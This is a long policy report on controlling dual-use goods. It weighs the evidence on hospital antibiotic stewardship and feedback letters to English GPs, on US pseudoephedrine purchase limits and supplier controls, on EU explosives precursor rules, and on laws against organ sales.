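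Two studies compared prior approval directly with later review, and both found later review more effective. This makes sense, because the reviewer has test results that weren't available when treatment began, and can shorten the course as well as question the prescription. CDC still recommends both, because only prior approval can improve the first dose.

Accreditation bodies require hospitals to have these programmes, and in 2019 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, made them a federal requirement. The share of hospitals reporting all seven elements that the CDC recommends had already risen from 41% in 2014 to 85% in 2018. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not measure how well the programmes work.

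### What the hospital studies found

The largest body of evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. For Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, published in 2017, reviewers collected 221 studies, of which 58 were randomised trials. Most came from North America or Europe. The main results of the randomised trials were:

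| Outcome | Without the programme | With the programme | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to hospital policy | 43% | 58% | 29 |
| Average length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | about 9 days | 14 |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% | 28 |

The pharmacy studies did not show whether cutting antibiotic use increases deaths. These trials followed nearly 16,000 patients and found no sign of an increase. Patients also left hospital about a day earlier. The reviewers judged 62% of the randomised trials to be at high risk of bias, but the better trials gave similar results. The finding applies only to hospital patients, because staff can restart their treatment if they get worse.

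The review distinguishes restriction (rules that limit what doctors can prescribe) from enablement (advice and feedback that help them prescribe well). Both improved compliance, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Enablement probably worked better with feedback, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials of enablement included it. Seven studies raised concerns that restrictive rules delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and other doctors. The evidence for this is weak, but the concern is serious because stewardship relies on doctors listening to the specialists.

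The review could not establish whether the programmes reduced resistance. Infections with resistant gram-negatives, a large group of bacteria, fell by a median of 12.9% across 11 studies, but the middle half of the results ranged from a fall of 35.3% to a rise of 25.2%. Infections with *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, fell by a median of 48.6% across seven studies. The reviewers had very little confidence in either result. CDC also describes the evidence on resistance as mixed. This is partly because patients bring in resistant bacteria from outside, so a hospital can improve its prescribing and see little change in its laboratory results.

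*Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally*, a newer synthesis by Zay Ya, Win and colleagues (2023), covers 52 studies from hospitals, nursing homes and primary care. After programmes began, the share of patients who received an antibiotic prescription fell by an average of 10 percentage points. Antibiotic consumption fell by 28% in the ten studies that measured it, with a plausible range of 8% to 44%.

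These averages are probably too high. Statistical tests suggested that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. The 28% figure also compares use before and after each programme, so it may include declines that had already begun. Prescriptions fell by only 6 percentage points in high-income countries. They fell by 30 points in poorer ones, but that figure is based on four estimates, from China and Iran. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since 33 of the 34 estimates of consumption showed a fall.

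### Letters to English doctors

Expert review of every prescription is expensive, and most antibiotic use happens outside hospitals. In 2014, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues tested a much cheaper form of feedback in England, reported in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (2016). They identified 1,581 general practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area, leaving out the most extreme, whose figures might have reflected errors or unusual patients. They randomly assigned half to receive a letter.

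The letter went to 3,227 doctors under the name of England's Chief Medical Officer. It told them their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in the area. It suggested three things they could do, including giving a patient a delayed prescription to use only if the illness did not improve. The doctors did not know they were in a trial.

Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter averaged 126.98 antibiotic items a month per 1,000 patients, weighted for age and sex, compared with 131.25 at the other practices. This 3.3% difference amounted to about 73,000 items, and printing and posting the letters cost about six pence per item avoided. The fall came almost entirely from penicillins and macrolides, the types doctors usually prescribe for coughs and sore throats. This suggests the doctors mostly cut prescriptions of little value, though the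 researchers did not measure patients' health.

The researchers also tested whether targeting patients would reduce prescribing more effectively. British doctors often feel under pressure to prescribe, and *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* cites official figures that 97% of patients who ask for antibiotics get them. In December the researchers randomly divided the same practices again and sent half of them posters and leaflets for patients. The materials had no significant effect on prescribing over the following months, and prescribing rose slightly in the month they arrived.

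A fall of 3.3% among high prescribers is small. Hallsworth and colleagues calculated that sending the letter to all the practices in the trial would have reduced national prescribing by 0.85%. But the effect did not fade during the six months. The Chief Medical Officer kept writing to high prescribers every winter, and later letters also reduced prescribing. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) describes an evaluation of the 2016–17 letter that found a fall of 3.69%.

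In 2018 Gold and colleagues tested other versions of the letter in three trials in 1,909 practices. Letters about broad-spectrum antibiotics did not reduce those drugs' share of prescribing compared with sending no letter. Adding a bar chart to the standard letter did not help either. Prescribing was already falling, which may have left less for a new letter to change.

A commentator in *The Pharmaceutical Journal*'s "Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%" raises a fair objection to the original letters, warning that some doctors prescribe more simply because of the patients they serve. Adjusting for age and sex removes only some of these differences. Still, a mistaken letter does limited damage because the doctor can disagree with it and go on treating patients as before, whereas a gatekeeper's mistaken refusal leaves the patient without the drug.

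### Access, Watch and Reserve

Reviewers need a way to decide which antibiotics deserve the most attention. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced one in 2017, when it sorted antibiotics into three categories. CIDRAP's *WHO: Global data highlight overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics*, from an infectious-disease news service, explains them:

| Category | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Access | First or second choice for common infections. These drugs are cheap and less likely to promote resistance. |
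| Watch | More severe infections. These drugs are usually broader and more expensive. |
| Reserve | Last resort for infections that resist several other drugs. |

These categories allow graded access. A country can make Access drugs easy to obtain and require specialist approval for Reserve drugs. Switching between drugs undermined Venezuela's partial restrictions, but under the WHO scheme a switch from a Watch drug to an Access drug is the intended result.

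Governments at a United Nations meeting in 2024 adopted a declaration calling for Access drugs to make up 70% of antibiotic use by 2030. In 2022, according to CIDRAP, these drugs made up 52% of use across the 60 countries and territories that supplied data, and only 19 of them had reached 70%.

Because the target is a share, a country can meet it even as its total antibiotic use rises. Suppose a country uses 10 daily doses per 1,000 people, of which 5.2 are Access drugs. It can reach 70% by replacing 1.8 doses of other antibiotics with Access drugs, or by adding 6 doses of Access drugs, which would raise total use by 60%. Total use therefore needs monitoring too. It varied almost ninefold, from 7.7 daily doses per 1,000 people in Oman to 67.7 in Iran.

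Too little use is also a problem, and a steward who looks only for overuse can mistake it for success. Eight of the 60 countries and territories, all low- or middle-income, reported no use of Reserve antibiotics. Some of their patients may have died of infections that these drugs could have treated.

In October 2026, Fletcher's *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (2026) reported that action was lagging far behind the declaration's commitments. The following month, WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) gave the results of a survey of 183 countries. The number with a national plan had risen from 79 in 2017 to 173, but only 22% of countries said they had both funded and fully carried out their plan.

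About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotics in 2023. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports a WHO estimate that resistance could cause some 39 million deaths by 2050. Much of the world has yet to try stewardship on any scale, so these figures are not evidence that it fails where hospitals practise it properly.

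### The same trade-off for other medicines

The Center for Global Development's *Balancing Access with Stewardship* argues that the reasoning behind stewardship applies to all medicines, including those that do not lose their effectiveness with use. Governments control other drugs to prevent addiction, dangerous interactions, suicide or resale for recreational use. Besides using prices and taxes, they can require prescriptions, limit the quantity in each sale, confine a drug to certain settings, record every prescription in a central database or hold doctors liable for bad decisions.

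Almost all of these controls make it harder for some people to get a medicine that would help them. For example, a traveller who runs out of an ordinary drug abroad may be unable to buy it without seeing a local doctor, even if every pharmacy stocks it. The Center for Global Development therefore recommends weighing each control's benefits against its drawbacks and reviewing it regularly. For antibiotics, it favours strict controls on Reserve drugs and looser ones on Access drugs.

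The argument about access is convincing, but it uses "stewardship" so broadly that the word covers nearly every kind of drug regulation. A prescription requirement that nobody revisits only controls access. A prescription database is closer to stewardship because it lets a regulator see how doctors use a drug and change the rules accordingly. It may also restrict patients less, since a doctor can prescribe the drug first and explain the decision afterward if asked.

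Following the advice to loosen controls on Access drugs could also encourage misuse. These drugs include common penicillins, which Mexicans often took for winter colds before enforcement began. Looser controls make most sense where patients would otherwise get no treatment.

### When the conditions for stewardship are missing

Stewardship in hospitals and English general practices depends on four conditions: prescribers are identifiable, records show what they did, a professional body sets the standard, and most prescribers want to meet it.

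Feedback has to reach someone who can act on it, and it seems to work better when it is about that person's own conduct. English prescribing data identify the practice but not the individual doctor. In Australia, letters compared each doctor's prescribing with that of their peers, and prescribing fell by 12.3%, according to Gold and colleagues. The Australian letters also contained a bar chart, but the English trials suggest that the chart was not the reason. The original English trial also suggests that individual feedback matters, since the letter had less effect in larger practices, where each doctor could more easily assume that colleagues were responsible. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of the difference in results.

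Where people buy antibiotics from informal sellers, there may be no prescriber to contact. Hibbard and colleagues expect stewardship to take a different form in such places. Meagher reports that in Bangladesh, pharmacists do not control some of the outlets that dispense antibiotics, and more than half of the licences for antibiotic products are for Watch drugs. A regulator can still decide which products to license, but this only affects supply and cannot correct an individual misuse.

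Without records, a steward cannot tell a careful prescriber from a careless one. Only a little over half of the countries in the WHO survey said they monitor national antibiotic use, and 36% had a national laboratory equipped to test for resistance in all the selected bacteria and fungi. Stewards who lack this information are left with general education, which has a poor track record by itself. The English posters did not reduce prescribing, and Zay Ya and colleagues found no significant effect from training and guidelines alone. But a health system does not have to be rich to keep records. *Protocols, policies and practices for antimicrobial stewardship in hospitalized patients* describes a programme in three hospitals in Nepal that reviewed patients' charts and gave doctors feedback. Intravenous treatment for wounds and burns fell from 10.1 to 8.8 days.

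Doctors and hospitals take stewardship advice seriously because a professional body stands behind it. English doctors had reason to heed a letter from the Chief Medical Officer, though the trial could not separate the effect of the sender from that of the comparison in the letter. American hospitals also risk trouble with accreditors and regulators if they have no programme. Without such a body, somebody must first persuade users to accept a common standard. Local figures can sometimes do this. In Thailand, community leaders persuaded grocers to stop stocking antibiotics. But shopkeepers have no licence to lose and no colleagues who share a code of practice, so the standard depends on those leaders continuing to visit.

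Goodwill is the hardest condition to replace. Informing doctors by letter that they prescribe more than their peers works if they would rather not. A doctor who earns money from each prescription might ignore the letter, or even take it as a sign of good business. Changing how doctors are paid can change that response. Zay Ya and colleagues cite a Chinese children's hospital where prior approval, review and performance pay worked better together than a single measure. If the user wants to cause harm, feedback is useless, and only the restrictive parts of stewardship, such as refusing approval or withdrawing access, can help.

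Antibiotic resistance builds up over many treatments, so a reviewer who stops an unnecessary course on the third day prevents most of the harm from that course. If a single use of a good can cause a disaster, withdrawing access after a review may come too late, and the review may only establish who was responsible.

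## Precursor chemicals: purchase limits, records and supplier licences

A letter comparing customers with their peers will not deter someone who buys cold tablets to make methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, so rules on precursor chemicals try to block the harmful sale. They apply either at the shop counter or earlier, when a manufacturer or importer buys in bulk. They also create records that help the police find buyers afterwards. The best-studied rules cover pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that millions of people take and that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine.

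### Checks on the customer

Pseudoephedrine became available without a prescription in the United States in 1976. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect during 2006, still allows this but requires shops to keep the product behind the counter, check the customer's identification and record the purchase. It also limits each customer to 3.6 grams in a day and 9 grams in 30 days (Pharmacy Times, *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis*, 2022).

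These limits leave room for ordinary use. *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016) gives the maximum dose of pseudoephedrine as 0.24 grams a day, so a person who takes the maximum dose every day needs only 7.2 grams a month.

A paper logbook shows only what a customer bought in that shop, so a person who has reached the limit can go to another pharmacy and buy more. States began sharing the records electronically to prevent this. By 2016, 32 states used the National Precursor Log Exchange, which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. The seller scans the customer's identification, and the system adds up that person's purchases across shops and recommends refusing any sale that would exceed the limit. A seller who feels threatened can complete the sale, and the system then alerts the police. Freeman and colleagues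 report that the system blocked about 4% of attempted purchases in most years, and 5% in 2015.

In smurfing, members of a group each buy a legal amount using valid identification. Shared records cannot stop this because no single purchase looks wrong.

Some states therefore required a doctor or pharmacist to judge whether a customer needed pseudoephedrine. Oregon made the drug prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. Arkansas adopted a less strict rule in 2011. Its pharmacists can still sell the drug without a prescription, but only to people with Arkansas or military identification, and only after deciding that the customer has a medical need.

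### Checks on the supplier

Very few companies make pseudoephedrine, because the process requires a large industrial plant, so regulators can control the supply well before the medicine reaches a pharmacy. *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, a mid-1990s account by the Drug Enforcement Administration, describes how the US government came to do this. A 1988 law required suppliers of listed chemicals to keep records and notify the agency of imports and exports, and it let the agency stop suspicious shipments. After pressure from manufacturers, Congress exempted finished medicines, and illegal laboratories began using the exempt tablets within a month. A second law, passed in 1993, partly closed this gap and required importers, exporters and distributors to register with the agency.

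Registration works as a licence, since a company that loses it can no longer trade in the chemical legally. The DEA can also judge a supplier by where its products end up. In the early 2000s, for example, it suspended an import of 3,000 kilograms because medicines made from earlier shipments had turned up at illegal laboratories across the country. The 2005 act also capped total national imports at the amount the government considers necessary for legitimate needs.

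According to the DEA, by the mid-1990s official orders, seizures and voluntary withdrawals had stopped 20 domestic shipments totalling almost 31 tonnes, and legitimate chemical companies had helped to keep another 15.5 tonnes from suspect buyers. Bulk suppliers are well placed to do this because they have few customers and each order is large enough to be worth a phone call.

### What the reviews found

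Researchers have evaluated these rules for more than twenty years. *A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin, Sutherland and colleagues, 2011) found ten adequate studies covering 15 interventions, all in North America. Seven of the 15 reduced methamphetamine supply or use, by 12% to 77% depending on the measure. Two of the largest effects followed the closure of companies that were diverting chemicals to illegal producers. Most of the failures occurred where producers had another source of the chemical or dealers could import the drug. Users showed no sign of switching to other drugs.

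Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, brought this up to date. They searched 13 databases and found 26 studies of 37 interventions. Twenty of the studies came from the United States and 23 concerned methamphetamine, with three on cocaine and one on heroin. All but two used an interrupted time series, the design that researchers used for antibiotic sales in Brazil and Mexico. The reviewers counted 14 of the 37 interventions as effective:

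| Type of intervention | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Rules on retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closing a supplier that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

Some of the effects were very large, and they lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Action | Main changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| US wholesale controls, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%, cocaine price up 36%, methamphetamine hospital admissions in California down 35% | 2–5 years for heroin, 1–2 for cocaine, up to 3 for methamphetamine |
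| US controls on distributors, 1995 | Methamphetamine hospital admissions down 48–71% in three western states | Recovery began after six months |
| US control of one more cocaine chemical, 2006 | Cocaine price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery in 5–8 years of data |
| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico, past-year methamphetamine use down 35% in the United States | About a year in Mexico, with partial recovery in the United States by 2013 |

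Giommoni and colleagues conclude that controls on heroin and cocaine chemicals tend to have longer effects than those on methamphetamine chemicals, because heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and cannot move as easily. They estimate that the effect on methamphetamine usually lasts between four months and two years. Their own results for the Mexican closure fall outside that range, since American use was still below its earlier level seven years later.

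The cocaine result for 2006 is the most surprising in the review because it implies that an American rule on a single chemical reduced the number of cocaine users by about a third for years. The reviewers ask for stronger evidence and suggest a good test. Other countries get their cocaine from the same region, so if the rule disrupted production there, prices and use should have changed in those countries too.

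The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be reasonably low, but in seven of the studies another event could have caused the change. None of the studies looked closely at enforcement, so they cannot show whether a rule failed because it was badly designed or because nobody applied it. The most recent intervention was in 2010, and no eligible study covered fentanyl or other synthetic opioids.

The 14 successes also differ in what counted as "effective". Four of the seven successful retail rules were American state rules that reduced the number of illegal laboratories, with no sign of an effect on the drug's price or use. Excluding those four leaves three successes among 25 retail rules.

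### The 1995 action against bulk suppliers

Between May and December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, a closely related precursor, from three companies. Records from one manufacturer showed that it had bought about 191 tonnes in the previous 17 months, and investigators concluded that most of it had gone to methamphetamine producers. Under the later retail limit of 9 grams a month, about 1.25 million people would each have had to buy the maximum every month to obtain the same amount over the same period.

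Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
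| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. If the drug were a major cause of burglary and assault, that drop should have reduced both, at least for a few months, but neither clearly fell. Either the link is weaker than many police forces believed, or some users committed more crimes to pay the higher price, which would have hidden a fall among the others.

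The quick recovery limited the total benefit. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then climbed steadily back to normal over 18 months, the average reduction over that period would be 25%, and the action would have prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a large benefit from acting against a handful of companies, but far less than a lasting 50% cut would have been.

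An editorial by Reuter and Caulkins (2003), *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, gives reasons for caution about such findings. It responds to an earlier study that credited federal rules with sharp falls in hospital admissions in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Its objection to the 1989 result is strong. Emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana fell at about the same time, during a crackdown on cocaine, so something other than the precursor rule may have caused the fall in admissions. The 1995 result holds up much better, because national emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31% while those involving other drugs rose by 6%. The government's price series showed no increase in 1995, which conflicts with Dobkin and Nicosia's finding that prices tripled, although a four-month spike is easy to miss in a noisy quarterly series.

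It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The new federal controls on distributors came into force in August 1995, in the middle of the seizures. Giommoni and colleagues count the controls and the company closure as two separate successes, but both are probably credited with the same fall in Californian hospital admissions, measured at 48% in the studies of one and 50% in the study of the other. The law and the enforcement probably worked together.

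### What the retail rules achieved

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of pseudoephedrine on different dates, which let researchers compare states that had a rule with states that did not yet have one. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used a model of this kind:

Yₛₜ = β·Rₛₜ + αₛ + γₜ.

Y is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered in state s in month t. R is 0 before the state's rule and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of the rule. α allows for lasting differences between states, and γ for anything that affected the whole country in that month. γ matters because discoveries had already started falling in early 2004, before most states acted, and anyone who simply compared the numbers before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the rules.

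The rules reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. Total production capacity fell less, by about 26%, because small laboratories closed more often than large ones. The price of the drug, which averaged $49 per gram, hardly changed, with estimates ranging from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. The share of workers testing positive did not change either, and the data ruled out a change of more than about 10%. Hospital drug tests and arrests also showed no clear effect.

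The likely reason is that small laboratories supplied only a small part of the market. *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends in Small Toxic Lab Seizures* (McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate of about 20% for 2006. Removing 36% of that would cut total supply by only about 7%, and imports could easily make up the difference.

However, the laboratories themselves were dangerous. Many were in homes, where fires and toxic fumes injured children, neighbours and the police officers who came to close them. A rule that closes a third of them prevents harm to others even if nobody uses less of the drug. But one study in the 2025 review found that thefts, burglaries and serious assaults rose by roughly 3% after the state rules, possibly because some people who had made their own supply now had to pay for it.

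*Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that police discoveries of laboratories fell nationally until 2007, then rose again as people changed how they obtained and used pseudoephedrine. Freeman and colleagues give figures of 24,155 for 2004, 6,951 for 2007 and 15,314 for 2010.

Electronic records did not prevent this rebound. Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have on meth* (2013) reports the auditors' finding that tracking helped enforce the limits but did not reduce the number of laboratories, partly because of smurfing, in which several people each buy up to the legal limit and pool their purchases. Kentucky, which piloted the shared system in 2008, had 442 discoveries that year and 1,758 in 2011.

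In July 2012, Kentucky began limiting each person to 24 grams of pseudoephedrine a year without a prescription. Discoveries of meth labs fell to 999 in 2012 and 476 in 2013, a much steeper drop than in the country as a whole. The federal limit allows about 110 grams a year, so a group pooling its members' purchases needed more than four times as many people to buy the same amount under Kentucky's limit. Better purchase records seem to have helped mainly by making a tighter limit enforceable.

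Simple counts from the two prescription-only states can be misleading. Oregon had 632 discoveries in 2004 and 43 in 2007, the first full year of its prescription rule. But nearly all of that fall came before the rule took effect in July 2006, so few laboratories were left for it to close. Other western states had similar declines.

Mississippi is a better test, because it had 937 discoveries in 2010 and the legislature acted quickly, leaving little time for anyone to prepare. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs of Methamphetamine?* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compares Mississippi with a weighted average of other states, mostly Kentucky and Tennessee, whose earlier figures resembled Mississippi's. Over the next two years, police found 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 in the comparison. When the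 researchers repeated the calculation for every other state as if it had passed the law, none had as large a fall. The published version of the study reports a 77% reduction. In 2014, police found only two laboratories in Mississippi.

Again, the price of methamphetamine did not change. Cunningham and colleagues had no usable data on drug use in Mississippi, but the price should have risen if the rule had made the drug scarce. They also compared the benefit with the total harm from methamphetamine. In 2005, cleaning up laboratories cost $29 million nationwide and injuries from them cost $32 million, out of a total social cost of $23 billion. Small laboratories therefore accounted for less than 0.3% of the total, although people living near them bore much more than their share.

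### A few suppliers or millions of buyers

Controlling a few suppliers probably did more to reduce drug use than checking millions of customers. The 1995 action halved hospital admissions for a time, while the American retail rules barely changed consumption. In Mexico, treatment admissions fell sharply after the closure of one company in 2007. A prescription requirement that began that September had no measurable effect, possibly because the closure had already disrupted supply.

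In the 2025 review, half of the wholesale rules worked, compared with 28% of the retail rules. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because if both kinds of rule were equally likely to work, a gap at least that large in favour of wholesale rules would still occur by chance about one time in five. The main evidence for supplier controls is the size of the best-documented effects.

The effect of closing a supplier also depends on how concentrated the supply is. In 1995 a few companies were selling enormous quantities to illegal producers, so closing them removed much of the supply at once. A regulator gains much less from closing one supplier among hundreds. After the 1989 controls, producers turned almost immediately to the exempt tablets. Controls on suppliers can therefore fail if the same chemical remains easy to buy in shops, and retail limits are partly meant to prevent this.

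One advantage of retail rules was that their local effects could last. The number of laboratories in Mississippi was still falling four years after the state introduced its prescription rule, whereas the market recovered from the 1995 seizures within 18 months. A prescription rule can be the better choice for a state whose main problem is house fires caused by laboratories, but it would do little to reduce the number of people who use methamphetamine.

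### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Drug precursors are unusual among dual-use goods because the harm is common enough to measure. More than a million Americans use methamphetamine in a typical year, so the effect of a successful rule can show up in hospital records within months. Home-made bombs are far rarer, so regulators have much less evidence about whether rules on their ingredients work.

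EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying, owning or using restricted explosives precursors above set concentrations. A country may issue licences for some stronger products, up to a second limit, after considering why the applicant needs the product, whether a safer one would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses can buy restricted chemicals, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use and keep the information for 18 months.

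Anyone can buy the chemicals in the second group without a licence or a logbook entry. Sellers of either group, including online marketplaces, must report a transaction to the authorities within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the product is for, wants an unusual amount or refuses to show identification. Sellers may refuse the sale but must still report the attempt. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses.

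Asking sellers to report suspicious purchases spares most customers any inconvenience, but it relies on a cashier noticing something odd. It also produces many false alarms, because dangerous buyers are so rare. Suppose ten of every 10 million buyers are planning an attack, and sellers report 80% of them and 0.1% of everybody else. The police would receive eight useful reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones, or 1,250 innocent people for each attacker. That may still be worthwhile if most reports take a few minutes to check, but not if every report led to a police raid.

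The regulation replaced rules from 2013 that let each country choose between a ban, licences and a register of sales. EU lawmakers stated in its preamble that the earlier rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. This was their own judgment and was not based on a measured effect. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026.

Counting attacks could not settle whether the restrictions prevent them. If a country averages four attacks with home-made explosives every five years, a rule that halves the risk would lower the expected number to two. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer attacks in the next five years. The number of suspicious-transaction reports is no better a measure, since it rises both when sellers become more alert and when more suspicious people try to buy. The most useful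 evidence would come from investigations of individual plots, showing whether the plotters had trouble getting ingredients and whether a seller's report led the police to them.

### The cost to lawful buyers

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg note that the American retail rules burdened shops and people with colds, and that nobody had yet fully measured this burden. The largest estimates come from the industry. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) describes a study, backed by a manufacturers' association, which predicted that a national prescription rule would cut use of the medicine by 83%. The study also predicted that roughly 60 million people would not seek treatment for colds or allergies, and that states would lose $219.2 million in tax revenue over ten years.

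These figures deserve scepticism. Many of the 60 million would presumably take a different medicine. The lost tax is mostly money that shoppers keep, so it hurts state budgets but is hardly a loss to society. Freeman and colleagues, who discuss what appears to be the same analysis, found little explanation of how the figures were calculated. They also note that the association spent an average of almost $1.4 million a year on lobbying between 2010 and 2015, when it was fighting prescription rules. The government auditors, by contrast, found that such rules had unclear effects on consumers and limited effects on the health system in the states that had adopted them.

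In Arkansas, recorded sales of pseudoephedrine fell from 975,060 in 2009 to 120,435 in 2014, after pharmacists began judging each customer's need. Over the same period, annual discoveries of laboratories fell from 671 to 43, a drop of one laboratory for about every 1,360 sales lost. The true ratio of lawful sales lost is lower, because the police never find every laboratory and some of the lost sales were to smurfing groups or people from other states. Even so, many ordinary customers probably went without the medicine or bought something else.

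After the 2005 act, manufacturers reformulated many cold remedies with phenylephrine, another decongestant, so that shops could keep them on open shelves. In 2023 an expert panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that oral phenylephrine does not relieve congestion at the usual dose. Some customers who avoided the pharmacy counter were therefore paying for a drug that did not work, a loss that does not show up in sales figures.

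An annual cap is less restrictive than a prescription rule for most people. Kentucky's cap of 24 grams covers 100 days at the maximum dose, which is enough for colds but not for a year-round allergy. Freeman and colleagues reply that people with severe allergies usually see a doctor anyway and can ask for a prescription. Their argument is reasonable for patients who can easily see a doctor, but less so for the rural and uninsured patients who also suffer most from strict antibiotic rules.

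Supplier controls place almost none of these burdens on patients. Companies that already employ people to deal with regulators handle the registration and record-keeping, which barely affect the price of a packet of tablets. The controls are therefore easier to justify even if their benefit is temporary. Reuter and Caulkins warn that drug producers can adapt to a control while its burden on lawful users continues, so a rule that was worthwhile at first may not remain so. The warning applies most strongly to the retail limits, because Americans with colds still have to show identification two decades after the act, whether or not the check still keeps many laboratories closed.

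## Organ markets: banning payment through hospitals and insurers

Only Iran legally allows payment for a kidney. A government that wants to prevent such purchases can act through hospitals and insurers, because the buyer needs a laboratory, a surgical team and medicines for as long as the kidney works. Methamphetamine production is harder to control this way because a producer can make the drug from cold tablets in a kitchen.

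### What the law forbids

The bans make it a crime to pay a donor for an organ, but transplantation remains legal. Albertsen (2025), in *Ending the organ trade*, explains that a patient may pay a hospital for the operation, travel abroad for it and accept a kidney from a stranger. A legal transplant and an illegal one can be medically identical, so nobody can tell by examining the patient whether the donor was paid.

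American law did not address organ sales when H. Barry Jacobs, a doctor who had lost his licence, set up a company to buy kidneys from living people. Congress then banned the trade in 1984, and in 1991 the World Health Organization called on all countries to do the same.

The *Israel Transplant Law* (2008) bans giving or receiving money, a service or any other benefit for an organ. It also bans acting as a broker when somebody has promised such a reward. Donors can still recover their expenses, and the law allows swaps, in which two donors each give a kidney to the other's relative or acquaintance.

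A living donor must apply to a board of five: a senior doctor from a department that does no transplants, a psychiatrist or psychologist, a social worker, a lawyer and a member of the public. A hospital board handles donations to relatives, and a national board handles donations to anyone else, which are more likely to conceal a payment. The board meets the donor and the patient, separately if it wishes, and must refuse unless it is satisfied that the donor is acting freely and not for a reward. The head of the health ministry must then agree.

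These boards have to judge whether two people are telling the truth, which takes longer than a pharmacist's check for a prescription. They can take the time because there are so few cases. According to *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation*, Israel did fewer than 150 kidney transplants a year in the early 2000s.

### Laboratories, surgeons and insurers

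A transplant needs a laboratory to match the donor to the patient, surgeons to operate, and a doctor in the patient's home country to prescribe anti-rejection drugs afterwards. Any of them can report a suspicion or refuse to help.

Albertsen discusses making doctors check where a patient had the transplant before supplying anti-rejection drugs. The national transplant authority could usually confirm this quickly. If a patient left the waiting list and returned with a new kidney and no credible documents, the authorities could investigate, mainly to find the broker and the surgeon. But a frightened patient might avoid doctors altogether and lose the kidney.

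Insurers may be easier to control because there are few of them, they keep records, and a government can forbid a payment without catching any patient. Without a ban, they have a reason to help the trade, because a kidney bought abroad often costs them less than a conventional transplant. Several EU countries reimbursed illegal transplants until recently, according to Albertsen. *The rise and decline of Israel's participation in the global organ trade* (Efrat, 2013) attributes Israel's former policy of funding such transplants abroad to pleas from desperate patients and a wish to save money.

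The 2008 law allowed Israeli insurers to fund a transplant abroad only if it was legal there and nobody had paid for the organ. *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* reports that a court later dismissed a lawsuit against an insurer that had refused to cover a transplant in Kosovo. Without insurance, patients had to pay the whole bill themselves, which rich patients could still do. In Pakistan, the bill came to between $20,000 and $30,000 in the mid-2000s.

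### The Declaration of Istanbul

In spring 2008 the Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology brought together more than 150 doctors, officials, social scientists and ethicists from 78 countries, who agreed on the Declaration of Istanbul. The declaration defines and condemns organ trafficking, paid donation and travel abroad to buy organs. Sharma and Gupta (2023), in *Barriers and facilitators to the Implementation of the Declaration of Istanbul*, note that the declaration has no legal force.

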